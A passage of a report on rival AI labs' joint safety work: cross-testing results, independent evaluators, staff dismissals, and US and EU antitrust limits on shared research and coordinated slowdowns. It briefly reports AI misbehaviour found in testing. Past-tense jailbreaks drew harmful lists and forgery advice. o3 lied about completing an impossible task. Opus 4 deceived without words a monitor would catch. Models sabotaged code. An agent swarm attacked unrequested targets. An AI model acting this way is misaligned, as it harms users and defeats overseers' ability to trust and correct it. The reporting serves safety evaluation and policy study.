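| Obeying the right instructions | Give the model a secret password, then try to talk it into revealing it | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
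| Jailbreaks | Ask 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | The reasoning models and both Claude models mostly resisted; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave way more often |
| Hallucination (making up facts) | Ask factual questions without access to the web | The Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time; o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more errors |
| Scheming | Tempt the model to cheat or lie in 13 tasks, with 100 runs of each | Almost no difference between the companies; o3 and Sonnet 4 did best |

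Of the ways to disguise a harmful request, putting it in the past tense worked best against the Claude models. They refused to give the best ways to promote racism, but when asked what the best ways had been in the past, they gave a list with a disclaimer. OpenAI's o3 resisted better, but o4-mini sometimes complied. When a prompt asked how restaurant owners used to hide filthy kitchens from health inspectors, o4-mini explained how to forge the paperwork.

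OpenAI's models scored slightly better on the jailbreak tests, but when its staff read the answers, they found that most of this lead came from errors by the grading software, which tended to mark tactful refusals as failures. OpenAI could have left the scores alone if it had only wanted to look good. The grading errors were about as large as the differences between the best models, which is a reason to be cautious about ranking labs by automated safety tests.

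The hallucination results show how two labs can make opposite choices about the same problem. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also many more false ones. On a second set of short factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers, but the Claude models attempted fewer questions. It is hard to call either policy safer without knowing whether a user would rather have no answer or a doubtful one.

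In the scheming tests, which OpenAI designed with Apollo Research, one task was to write a program that sorts a million numbers in under a thousandth of a second. OpenAI's o3 worked out that this was impossible but claimed to have done it anyway. OpenAI found such deception easier to catch in o3 than in Opus 4 because o3 usually wrote in its reasoning that it was going to lie, while Opus 4 often misled people without using words that would alert a monitor.

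Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily), whistleblowing, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests and human oversight, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. All the tested models except o3 were sycophantic to some degree. None seemed seriously misaligned, and o3 behaved best, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse, including giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Engadget rates o4-mini as similar to Anthropic's own models, while Techzine groups it with the models more willing to help with misuse.

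Neither lab gave the other access to an unreleased model during the exercise, so the tests could not delay or change a launch. OpenAI released GPT-5 before the results came out and mentions its improvements several times, but the comparison did not include it. OpenAI had developed most of its scheming tasks, and its tests of conflicting instructions, by looking for weaknesses in its own models, so the tests could miss weaknesses that only Claude has. OpenAI looked at what models tend to do under pressure and did not try to estimate how often they would do it in ordinary use.

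OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems OpenAI was already working on. At least for OpenAI, the testing seems to have confirmed known problems more often than it found new ones, though Anthropic tried some situations that OpenAI had not emphasised, such as whistleblowing and conversations about spirituality. Confirmation still has some value when it comes from a competitor with reason to look for faults. But each lab knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, which may have encouraged politeness.

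### What came after the exercise

OpenAI called the exercise a pilot and expected standard testing tools to make later rounds easier. Some later work used other arrangements. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud in experiments. One author works for the UK AI Security Institute, two work for Anthropic, and others come from research organisations that don't build frontier models. Anyone can run tests like these on a model that is already on sale, but they need the developer's help to switch off its outer safeguards.

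Labs have also begun to let in independent testers. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce started work inside OpenAI in November 2026, according to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They examine its models, safeguards and monitoring systems in a secure on-site environment, under rules on conflicts of interest and on when they may publish. Because these testers don't sell rival models, they can see things that OpenAI would be unlikely to show Anthropic.

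It is disputed whether the evaluators can see enough. Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get the same access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of testers but argues that the November programme falls well short of that promise.

Staff of competing companies have also published research together. In 2025, researchers from several labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote a paper on chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer. They argued that reading it is an effective but fragile way to catch a model planning to deceive, because future models may stop reasoning in a form people can follow. Labs have a common interest in this warning because if one of them finds that unreadable reasoning is cheaper or faster, the others may have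 to adopt it to keep up, and all of them would then lose a way of checking their models.

Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme and researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, studied the written rules that developers give their models. They generated more than 300,000 situations in which a model has to choose between two principles, such as helping a user and being fair to others. According to Anthropic, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI often chose differently, and so did models from the same company. The experiment also exposed contradictions in the rules. Any developer can use such findings, and publishing them reveals no training methods, which helps explain why companies share this kind of work.

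### Where rivalry gets in the way

The labs' terms of service generally forbid customers from using a model's answers to build a competing model. These terms are the labs' main contractual defence against distillation, but they apply equally to an American start-up with careful safety practices and a Chinese company copying their models. They can also hinder safety research. Software that detects distillation could flag a study that sends hundreds of thousands of systematic prompts to several companies' models, and a researcher at a rival lab has a less convincing explanation than one at a university.

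Labs can also withdraw a rival's access when relations worsen. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access shortly after the 2025 tests, following a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Testing that depends on a rival's goodwill can therefore end just when competition is fiercest and an outside check would be most useful.

OpenAI and Anthropic both sought control over what outside auditors could publish about them, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), which summarises a Reuters investigation. Anthropic acknowledged that it approved reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended making cuts to protect confidential information. Companies do have secrets to protect, and a report on a model's weaknesses might help attackers. But readers of an edited report can't tell whether the company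 removed trade secrets or findings that would embarrass it.

Some research may remain unpublished. A researcher who left OpenAI accused the company of suppressing unwelcome findings about the economic effects of AI. OpenAI denied this and said it had expanded its economic research, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, had hinted at limits on publishing when he left in October 2024. These complaints suggest that a lab's decision to publish can depend on how the result makes it look, though they are not about technical safety work and come from people who had fallen out with the company or chosen to leave it.

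The public usually learns of a safety incident only if the lab chooses to disclose it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, draws this lesson from the dismissal of three OpenAI researchers, which became public in early October 2026.

### The October 2026 dismissals

The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two had worked on the investigation into the July break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told the company's safety oversight bodies that all three had helped start the joint paper on chain of thought before they joined OpenAI.

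OpenAI announced on October 9 that it had dismissed the researchers after an investigation found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say what information was involved or who had received it.

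The researchers reject this. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was doing "cross-company work" on OpenAI's commitments to keep its models' behaviour open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. The researchers also denied being the source of a leak to The Information, a technology news site.

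The public record doesn't show who is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who passes on confidential material, even for an admirable purpose, and employment disputes often depend on details that neither side publishes. But Korbak and colleagues raised a concern that applies whichever side is right. They wrote that their coworkers no longer knew which contacts with outsiders were acceptable, and that something normal a month earlier might now get them fired. Even if OpenAI's rules were as clear as it maintains, at least three experienced researchers misjudged them or disagreed about what they meant.

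Much of the cooperation between labs depends on individual researchers. Someone who notices a flaw has to decide whether to contact a counterpart at another company, how much to explain, and whether to ask a lawyer first. After the dismissals, a cautious employee will probably ask first and share less. A channel like the Forum's can reduce the personal risk because the employer has approved it in advance, but it covers only three categories of information. An informal discussion about how to keep future models' reasoning readable might not fit any of them.

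### Is it the law or the money?

People who want an antitrust exemption for safety work tend to blame the law for the labs' reluctance to share. An article in Just Security calls antitrust fear a central factor, though it accepts that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may matter too. It reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' worries in private, and that legal review can take so long that busy researchers don't bother to ask for it. In late 2024 the US antitrust agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them, which left lawyers with less to rely on. The article's writers helped shape the bill that would provide the exemption, so they have a stake in this explanation, but the withdrawal of the guidelines is on the public record.

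Federal officials have not sounded eager to prosecute. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, called the AI market competitive and urged antitrust enforcers to be wary of intervening, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Companies still face legal risk because customers and states can sue too. Four consumers did so in September over the alleged slowdown. Beyond antitrust, Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on export controls and on whether information that companies volunteer to the government might later become public.

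The labs' failure to discuss countermeasures against distillation is the best evidence that competition law holds them back. They have strong commercial reasons to stop foreign rivals copying their models, and the US government wants them to do it. Without legal concerns, they would surely have discussed countermeasures by now, and their failure to do so is hard to explain otherwise. Meserole's organisation would benefit from looser rules, and companies may have talked outside the Forum, but it would be odd for the Forum's director to give Congress false testimony under oath about what its members had discussed there.

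Antitrust law explains much less of what the labs withhold from people who don't compete with them. It gives OpenAI and Anthropic little reason to edit an independent auditor's report, and it doesn't make a company hold back an awkward research result. The labs have been guarded with auditors and the public as well as rivals, which suggests that they also want to protect their trade secrets and reputations, and that they are sometimes genuinely worried about helping attackers.

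Clearer law would therefore probably help most with work that already serves the labs' commercial interests, such as catching copiers and hackers. It would do less to get a lab to tell its rivals that its own next model is dangerous, because doing so would still reveal how far ahead the lab is, or how badly its safeguards work.

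## What does competition law allow?

US and EU competition law probably allow most of the safety work that frontier labs do together today, but they restrict joint decisions about products, release dates and prices much more tightly. The main provisions are short, so lawyers advising AI companies have to reason from cases about other industries, including baking, engineering and college football.

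### Is there an agreement?

The central US provision is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements "in restraint of trade", so a court first asks whether two or more independent companies agreed to anything. A lab that delays a model because its own tests raised concerns has made no agreement. Felstead adds that courts have refused to treat rivals as conspirators just because they watch each other and act alike. If one lab announces a longer testing period and a second lab, now feeling less rushed, does the same, that alone is lawful.

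An agreement doesn't need to be in writing, and an understanding reached over dinner can be enough. In a criminal case, prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone carried it out.

Members of a consortium have usually signed a contract, which is clear evidence of an agreement, so any dispute will be about whether that agreement unreasonably restrains competition.

### The per se rule and the rule of reason

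Under the per se rule, courts condemn some kinds of agreement outright, mainly those that fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. The plaintiff doesn't have to show that the agreement harmed competition, and the companies can't defend themselves by pointing to its benefits. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that even considering the claimed benefits of a price-fixing scheme would have been a legal error.

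Good intentions don't excuse an agreement that restricts competition. If two labs promise not to undercut each other's prices so that both can afford more safety research, Felstead warns that courts could treat this as price-fixing, whatever the labs do with the money. Two labs would be dividing a market if they agreed that one would serve businesses and the other consumers, even if their aim was to avoid duplicating work.

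Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. They look closely at the industry and at the agreement's purpose and effects. Defendants are much more likely to win under this test, but winning may take a long and expensive lawsuit.

An agreement of a forbidden type can escape the per se rule if it is part of something useful, but it may still be illegal. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court noted that teams can't play unless they agree on matters such as the size of the field and the number of players. It therefore applied the rule of reason to the college association's limits on televised games, but still struck them down.

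The same idea applies to restrictions inside a research project. When one lab tests another's model, the owner may insist that the tester not train on the model's answers. This restricts the tester, but the owner would be unlikely to share the model without it. The labs don't need to charge the same price to run the test, so a promise to do so would not be protected just because it was in the same contract.

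The Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring antitrust suits, although only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. Private plaintiffs bring most of the suits and can normally collect three times their losses. An administration that supports safety cooperation can promise not to sue, but it can't stop a lab's customers from suing.

### Does safety count as a justification?

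Labs would naturally defend a restriction on competition by arguing that it makes AI safer. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a very similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

The society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers, who worked on projects such as bridges, airports and factories. Its code of ethics barred them from discussing fees with a prospective client until the client had chosen an engineer. If the client insisted on comparing prices first, the engineer had to withdraw. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead to deceptively low bids, which would tempt engineers to do inferior work and endanger the public.

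The trial court never decided whether price competition made structures less safe, and the Supreme Court held that it didn't need to. The society's safety argument depended on the ban keeping fees higher than they would otherwise have been, so it confirmed the harm to competition. The Court called this defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It explained that under the rule of reason, judges may consider only how an agreement affects competition, not every reasonable argument for it. Congress has decided that competition is good policy, and an industry that considers itself an exception has to persuade Congress. Five of the eight justices who took part joined this reasoning.

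The Court also upheld an injunction that stopped the society from publishing any official opinion that competitive bidding was unethical. So a consortium can't assume that issuing guidance rather than rules keeps it within the law.

If labs agreed to compete less because competition makes them careless, they would be repeating the engineers' argument. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the 1978 decision arguably prevents courts and agencies from weighing any benefit unrelated to competition against a loss of competition.

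The decision still allows several kinds of safety measure. An engineer acting alone may lawfully refuse to quote a price before understanding the job, and a client may choose to put quality ahead of cost. Some ethical rules can also promote competition. The Court told the society it could ask the trial court to allow a narrower guideline against deceptively low bids. An AI equivalent might be a rule against misreporting safety test results, which would help customers compare models.

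A restriction can also be lawful because it makes a useful transaction possible. The Court cited an English case from 1711 in which the seller of a bakery promised not to compete with the buyer. The promise covered only the local area and lasted a limited time. Without it, few people would have wanted to buy the bakery.

Safety is therefore easiest to count as a benefit to competition when it is part of the product's quality. For example, a joint test that shows a bank which chatbots leak account details helps labs compete on security. The argument is much weaker for dangers to outsiders, such as a model that helps someone make a pathogen, because preventing that harm doesn't obviously make the market more competitive. Yet harm to outsiders is one of the best economic reasons for labs to cooperate. This problem is more serious for agreements that restrict what labs do than for shared research.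 If a lab tells its rivals how to block dangerous questions about viruses and leaves them free to ignore the method, it restricts very little and so has little to justify.

### Extra protection for joint research

Congress passed a law in 1984 that gave joint research special protection, after supporters argued that the threat of antitrust suits was holding back American technology. In 1993 Congress extended the law to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, according to the U.S. Code.

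The Act covers a wide range of joint work, including theoretical analysis, experiments, the testing of prototypes, the exchange of research information and the running of shared facilities. Felstead thinks it would probably cover labs that design attacks on their models together or exchange technical benchmarks. It gives companies three advantages:

- Courts must judge the venture under the rule of reason.
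- Companies that notify the Justice Department and the FTC of the venture can limit damages to the plaintiff's actual losses. A customer who lost $100 million would get $100 million instead of $300 million.
- Companies that win the case may be able to recover their legal fees.

The guarantee of rule-of-reason review applies to people "making or performing a contract" to carry out a joint venture. Felstead points out that this may exclude less formal cooperation. Two researchers at different labs who swap ideas by text message may be doing the kind of work Congress wanted to encourage, but they would have trouble claiming that guarantee.

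The Act also doesn't protect exchanges of information on costs, sales, prices or marketing unless the research reasonably requires them. Nor does it protect dividing a market or agreeing to restrict what a member sells or distributes, so an agreement to pause development would probably fall outside the Act. Ordinary antitrust law applies to these excluded activities. They aren't automatically illegal, but a restriction on output may well be illegal per se.

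In 2004 Congress extended the Act to organisations that develop standards. To qualify, an organisation must operate with openness, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus, according to the U.S. Code's *Cooperative Research*. The Frontier Model Forum would struggle to show a balance of interests because all its members are large developers. MLCommons, which opens its working group to anyone, looks closer to what Congress intended.

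The 2004 extension is of limited use to AI companies because the U.S. Code's definition of a standards organisation excludes "the parties participating" in it. If MLCommons qualified, it would be protected, but Google and Microsoft would not gain that protection merely by helping to write the benchmark.

### Can labs get an answer in advance?

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states how the department would respond to a planned collaboration. The department normally answers that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to state its intentions. Even a favorable answer describes only the department's present intentions, so it can still sue later, and private plaintiffs can sue regardless.

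Felstead found no legal barrier to frontier labs asking for such a letter, and suggested that they hadn't asked because a non-committal answer would leave them more uncertain and afraid of an investigation. Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins is more optimistic about the existing options, and argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests.

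From 2000 to 2024, companies could also consult the Justice Department and FTC's general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These included "safety zones" in which the agencies would presume that a collaboration was lawful. One covered companies with a combined market share of 20 percent or less. Another covered research projects for which at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes.

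Felstead doubts that either zone would have helped frontier labs. That seems right for a project with all six Forum members. But two labs working together might have qualified under the research test if, for example, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI were each doing comparable safety work of their own.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines on December 11, 2024 (Cadwalader, *In a Once in a Generation Opportunity*, 2026). They argued that the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and didn't reflect how antitrust law had developed (Felstead, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. He later said, as FTC chair, that the decision had left millions of businesses "in the dark".

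In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance and asked for comments by April 24 on subjects such as joint licensing, algorithmic pricing and data sharing, according to the Justice Department. AI safety wasn't among the examples in their announcement. The agencies were still working on the update on July 1, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and don't appear to have published a replacement by early December.

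New guidelines may not give AI companies everything they want. Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree to limit AI development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

### The European rules

American labs with customers in Europe also have to comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A breach can cost a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) applies Article 101 to 14 forms of AI cooperation.

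Article 101(1) prohibits agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. It also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of competing, without a formal agreement. Restrictions "by object", such as price-fixing and limits on output, resemble per se offences in the United States because the European Commission doesn't have to prove that they caused harm. Unlike under the US per se rule, companies can in theory justify these restrictions, but Hua and Belfield think they would rarely succeed.

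Exchanging information is a particular legal risk for AI labs. Rivals can break competition law by exchanging information that makes it easier to predict each other's behaviour, including research programmes and product plans as well as prices. The risk is greatest when the information is confidential, recent and about a single company, and when the companies have a large market share. Sharing test results for a leading lab's next model would meet all these conditions.

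Companies can defend an agreement under Article 101(3) if they prove four things:

- It improves products or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction is indispensable to that benefit.
- Enough competition remains in the market.

Safety can count as a benefit under this test. In 1994 the Commission accepted a joint venture between the glassmakers Asahi and Saint-Gobain partly because their new car glass would make driving safer. But the companies need convincing evidence of the benefit, and Hua and Belfield note that it is easier to measure a car's emissions or the battery life of a fire alarm than the benefit of keeping dangerous research away from criminals. They also acknowledge a narrower reading of Article 101(3), under which only economic efficiencies count.

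European judges have been more sympathetic to professional rules than the US Supreme Court was to the engineers. In *Wouters* (2002), the EU's highest court held that a Dutch bar association's rule could fall outside Article 101(1) if the association reasonably considered it necessary for the proper practice of law. AI labs would struggle to rely on this case because the rule had a public-law character that an agreement between private companies lacks.

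The European Commission's 2023 block exemption automatically covers research and development agreements that meet set conditions, so the companies don't have to prove the four points themselves. Competitors qualify only if their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25 percent. The Forum's six members would almost certainly exceed that together, and two leading labs might too, depending on how regulators defined the market. An agreement above the limit may still be legal, but the labs have to assess it under Article 101.

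The Commission's reasoning also fits frontier labs poorly. The Commission expects joint research to be most useful when the partners bring complementary skills or assets, but frontier labs have much the same skills. However, the Japanese consortia that Branstetter and Sakakibara studied did best when their members used similar technology.

Standards get more favourable treatment. Hua and Belfield conclude that even an influential standard will generally be lawful if companies remain free to ignore it, all affected competitors can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, and anyone can use it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. They found that the Partnership on AI's standards were voluntary and public, but that it was hard to tell how the organisation made its decisions. Their analysis relies on guidelines that the Commission replaced in 2023, so some details may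 be out of date.

### Which activities carry the most risk?

The analyses by Felstead and by Hua and Belfield support the following order of safety activities, from least to most risky, although neither gives a full ranking.

| Activity | Risk in its usual form | Main reason | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Low | They describe technical failures that have already happened | Details of unreleased models |
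| Common standards | Low if voluntary | Customers can compare products, and each lab can do more than the standard requires | Binding limits, or rules that keep rivals out |
| Sharing safety methods | Low to moderate | This is joint research, but it can reveal a lab's research plans | Methods that mainly improve the product |
| Cross-testing | Low for released models, moderate for unreleased ones | Testers may learn what a rival is about to sell | Discussing launch dates, or letting a rival delay a release |
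| Pooling computing power | Moderate | Computing power is a major cost, and its use can reveal a lab's plans | Deciding together how much each lab may use for its products |

Incident reports come first partly because US officials have already approved something similar. The agencies did so in their 2014 statement on cyberattacks, and in 2015 Congress passed an antitrust exemption for companies that exchange information about cyber threats. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the exemption already covers some research shared between frontier labs. A report that attackers are stealing data through a chatbot would fit that law better than a report that a model had lied to its testers.

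Common standards range from almost harmless, like the European carmakers' shared filler neck, to plainly illegal, like their agreement on tank sizes.

The risk of sharing a safety method depends on how labs share it. Publishing a paper gives everyone the same information, and no competitor receives anything private. Lending a researcher to a rival is riskier, because that person will see more than the project requires. Hua and Belfield suggest placing visiting researchers only in safety teams, training them in competition law and restricting by contract what they may pass on, but they doubt that these measures would stop every leak. But SEMATECH's members found that technology spread most easily through this kind of contact.

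Pooling computing power is the hardest kind of collaboration to classify under competition law. The US research Act covers shared facilities. Hua and Belfield warn that reporting how much computing power a project used is especially sensitive, because it reveals a key part of a lab's costs. They don't assess pooling, but labs that share a cluster could learn the same thing about each other from its schedule. The labs could reduce this risk by having a separate operator run the cluster, reserve it for safety work and keep each lab's usage confidential.

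The clearest disagreement is over cross-testing. Felstead thinks cross-testing is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns in the United States, and prefers direct contact between labs because it lets them share expertise in more depth. Felstead sees uncertainty about the law as the main obstacle, and suggests in the later article that fear of regulators may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025.

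Hua and Belfield see a problem with labs testing their competitors' models. If an independent institute could do the same tests, a lab doesn't need to show its model to a competitor, so the arrangement may fail the European requirement that every restriction be indispensable. They would allow direct testing if no one but rival labs had the necessary skills, provided that the labs shared no more than the tests required.

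The papers differ on this partly because they examine different laws and partly because they make different proposals. Felstead wants governments to make direct cooperation safer, while Hua and Belfield want labs to reorganise their cooperation to fit the existing rules. Felstead's view is more convincing for released models, since any customer can already use them and a test reveals little about future plans. For unreleased models, Hua and Belfield's argument has become stronger since 2021, because METR, Apollo Research and other independent groups now work inside OpenAI, which makes it harder to argue that only a competitor could do the testing.

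Using an independent tester doesn't protect labs if the tester passes one lab's secrets to another. In 2008 a European court upheld a decision against AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that had helped chemical companies run a cartel, even though it sold no chemicals. An institute that tests several labs' models can tell each lab how its own models failed and publish combined results, but it should not tell one lab what another is about to release.

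## May rival labs agree to slow down?

Of all the safety measures that rival labs could take together, a joint slowdown is the most likely to break competition law. It is an output restriction, which US courts normally condemn under the per se rule. It may also be the most valuable safety measure open to the industry, as Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

The case for slowing down is that AI is improving faster than people are learning to make it safe. METR has found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles about every four months, and Felstead doubts that safeguards are keeping up. But a lab that stops alone achieves little. Anthropic has conceded that stopping alone would mainly change which lab was in front. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all labs to halt training for six months.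 Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab stopped, probably because none could be confident that the others would follow.

### Why an effective pause looks like a cartel

Anthropic has said that a credible pause would require several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to verify that the others had stopped. They would also need to settle in advance what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work would also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement.

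| Feature | Why a pause needs it | What a plaintiff could show with it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | No lab will stop unless it expects the others to stop | The labs made an agreement |
| Notice | Labs have to learn that a dangerous ability has appeared | Rivals exchanged information about unreleased models |
| Verification | A lab could gain by secretly continuing | Rivals monitored each other's output |
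| Penalties | A lab may decide that cheating is worth it | The agreement held back labs that wanted to go faster |

Oil producers that want to raise prices need much the same things as labs that want to slow down together: quotas, production figures and a way to punish a member that pumps too much.

A pause is a collective action problem because each lab may do better by racing, whether or not its rival pauses. If breaking the pause carried a fine larger than the gain from racing, both labs would keep to it. But a contract in which two rivals agree to fine each other for releasing products early would be very strong evidence for a plaintiff in a competition case. Dropping the fine and the contract would improve the labs' legal position, but the pause would probably collapse.

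### How coordinated pausing would work

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out the most developed proposal in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). As Felstead describes it, their scheme has five steps:

1. *Testing.* Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. *Individual pause.* When a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
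3. *Coordinated pause.* Other developers receive notice of the failure and do the same with their own similar models and research.
4. *Investigation.* Developers analyse the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. *Resumption.* Work starts again only when the developers reach certain safety thresholds.

If a lab finds that its new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, it may lawfully shelve the model on its own. But under an agreement to slow down together, a rival may also have to stop training a similar model, even though nobody has found anything wrong with that model and customers are waiting for it. This raises an antitrust problem because one company's failed test keeps another company's product off the market.

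The scheme also needs tests that every lab trusts. A lab that is far behind may lose little if a failed test stops both it and the leader, so it has some reason to overstate dangers. Labs could also easily disagree about which models are similar. These are practical reasons to let an outsider decide, whether or not the law requires it.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Felstead's analysis of their legal risk comes to roughly this:

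| Version | What the labs promise | Risk under US antitrust law | Practical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though the public may press them to stop | Low | A lab that stops can't count on the others |
| Mutual auditor | Each lab separately promises one auditor that it will stop when its own or another lab's model fails | Substantial, but easier to defend | Labs can refuse to sign |
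| Pausing agreement | The labs promise one another to commission tests, report failures and stop | High, and possibly illegal per se | Labs can refuse to sign, and a court may not enforce it |
| Pausing requirement | Nothing, because the law obliges each lab to stop | Very low | Lawmakers have to act |

The mutual auditor is the hardest version to judge. No lab signs anything with a rival, but each contract still lets one lab's failure stop another lab's work, so a court could treat the whole arrangement as a joint output restriction. The labs would have a better argument for the rule of reason if the auditor were independent and used objective tests that left it no discretion. Courts also sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to unfamiliar arrangements, and no court has much experience with pausing AI. Felstead also suggests that the auditor could count as a standards body under the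 2004 extension of the research Act. Even then, the extension would give the labs themselves little protection, since it excludes participating companies.

A court might strike down a pause even if it agreed to apply the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a defence of the engineers' ban on competitive bidding, and labs would be making a similar case. Felstead thinks a court might be more charitable to a pause triggered by tests, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mainly on people who aren't customers. A lab's chief lawyer would still have to advise on the risk of years in court and triple damages.

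OpenAI's charter has for years committed the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. A typical trigger, according to the charter, would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI could stop competing without making any agreement, but Felstead points out that the other project would presumably have to consent to being assisted, and the two companies might then have an agreement under which one of them leaves the market. The promise is vague enough that OpenAI may never have to act on it.

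### From an open letter to a lawsuit

By late June 2026, Anthropic had said publicly that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead warned at the time that the company's lawyers might have good reason to advise against any such agreement.

On July 28 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The letter posed little antitrust risk because it was addressed to a government. US law generally allows competitors to lobby together, even for rules that would reduce competition among them.

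Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the request for a waiver. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on September 12, gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in the Hugging Face incident that July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers.

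Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026, in his view, models had become so informative that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- Each lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
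- Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Of these steps, antitrust law threatens the middle one. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to Stan, he wrote that government mediation would help and that some safety conversations would require a narrow antitrust waiver.

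By that evening, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with the call to slow down, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Parekh also counts Satya Nadella of Microsoft as a supporter. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to the labs, had dissented two days earlier. Sam Altman's most specific promise was for OpenAI to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

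Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. According to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026), Altman also wrote that pacing is not the same as stopping. The next day, Chris Lehane of OpenAI confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, and three days later the companies were sued.

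### What *Buist v. Anthropic* alleges

Four paying users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers*. They allege that the companies broke Section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. They want to represent other subscribers in a class action, and are asking for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

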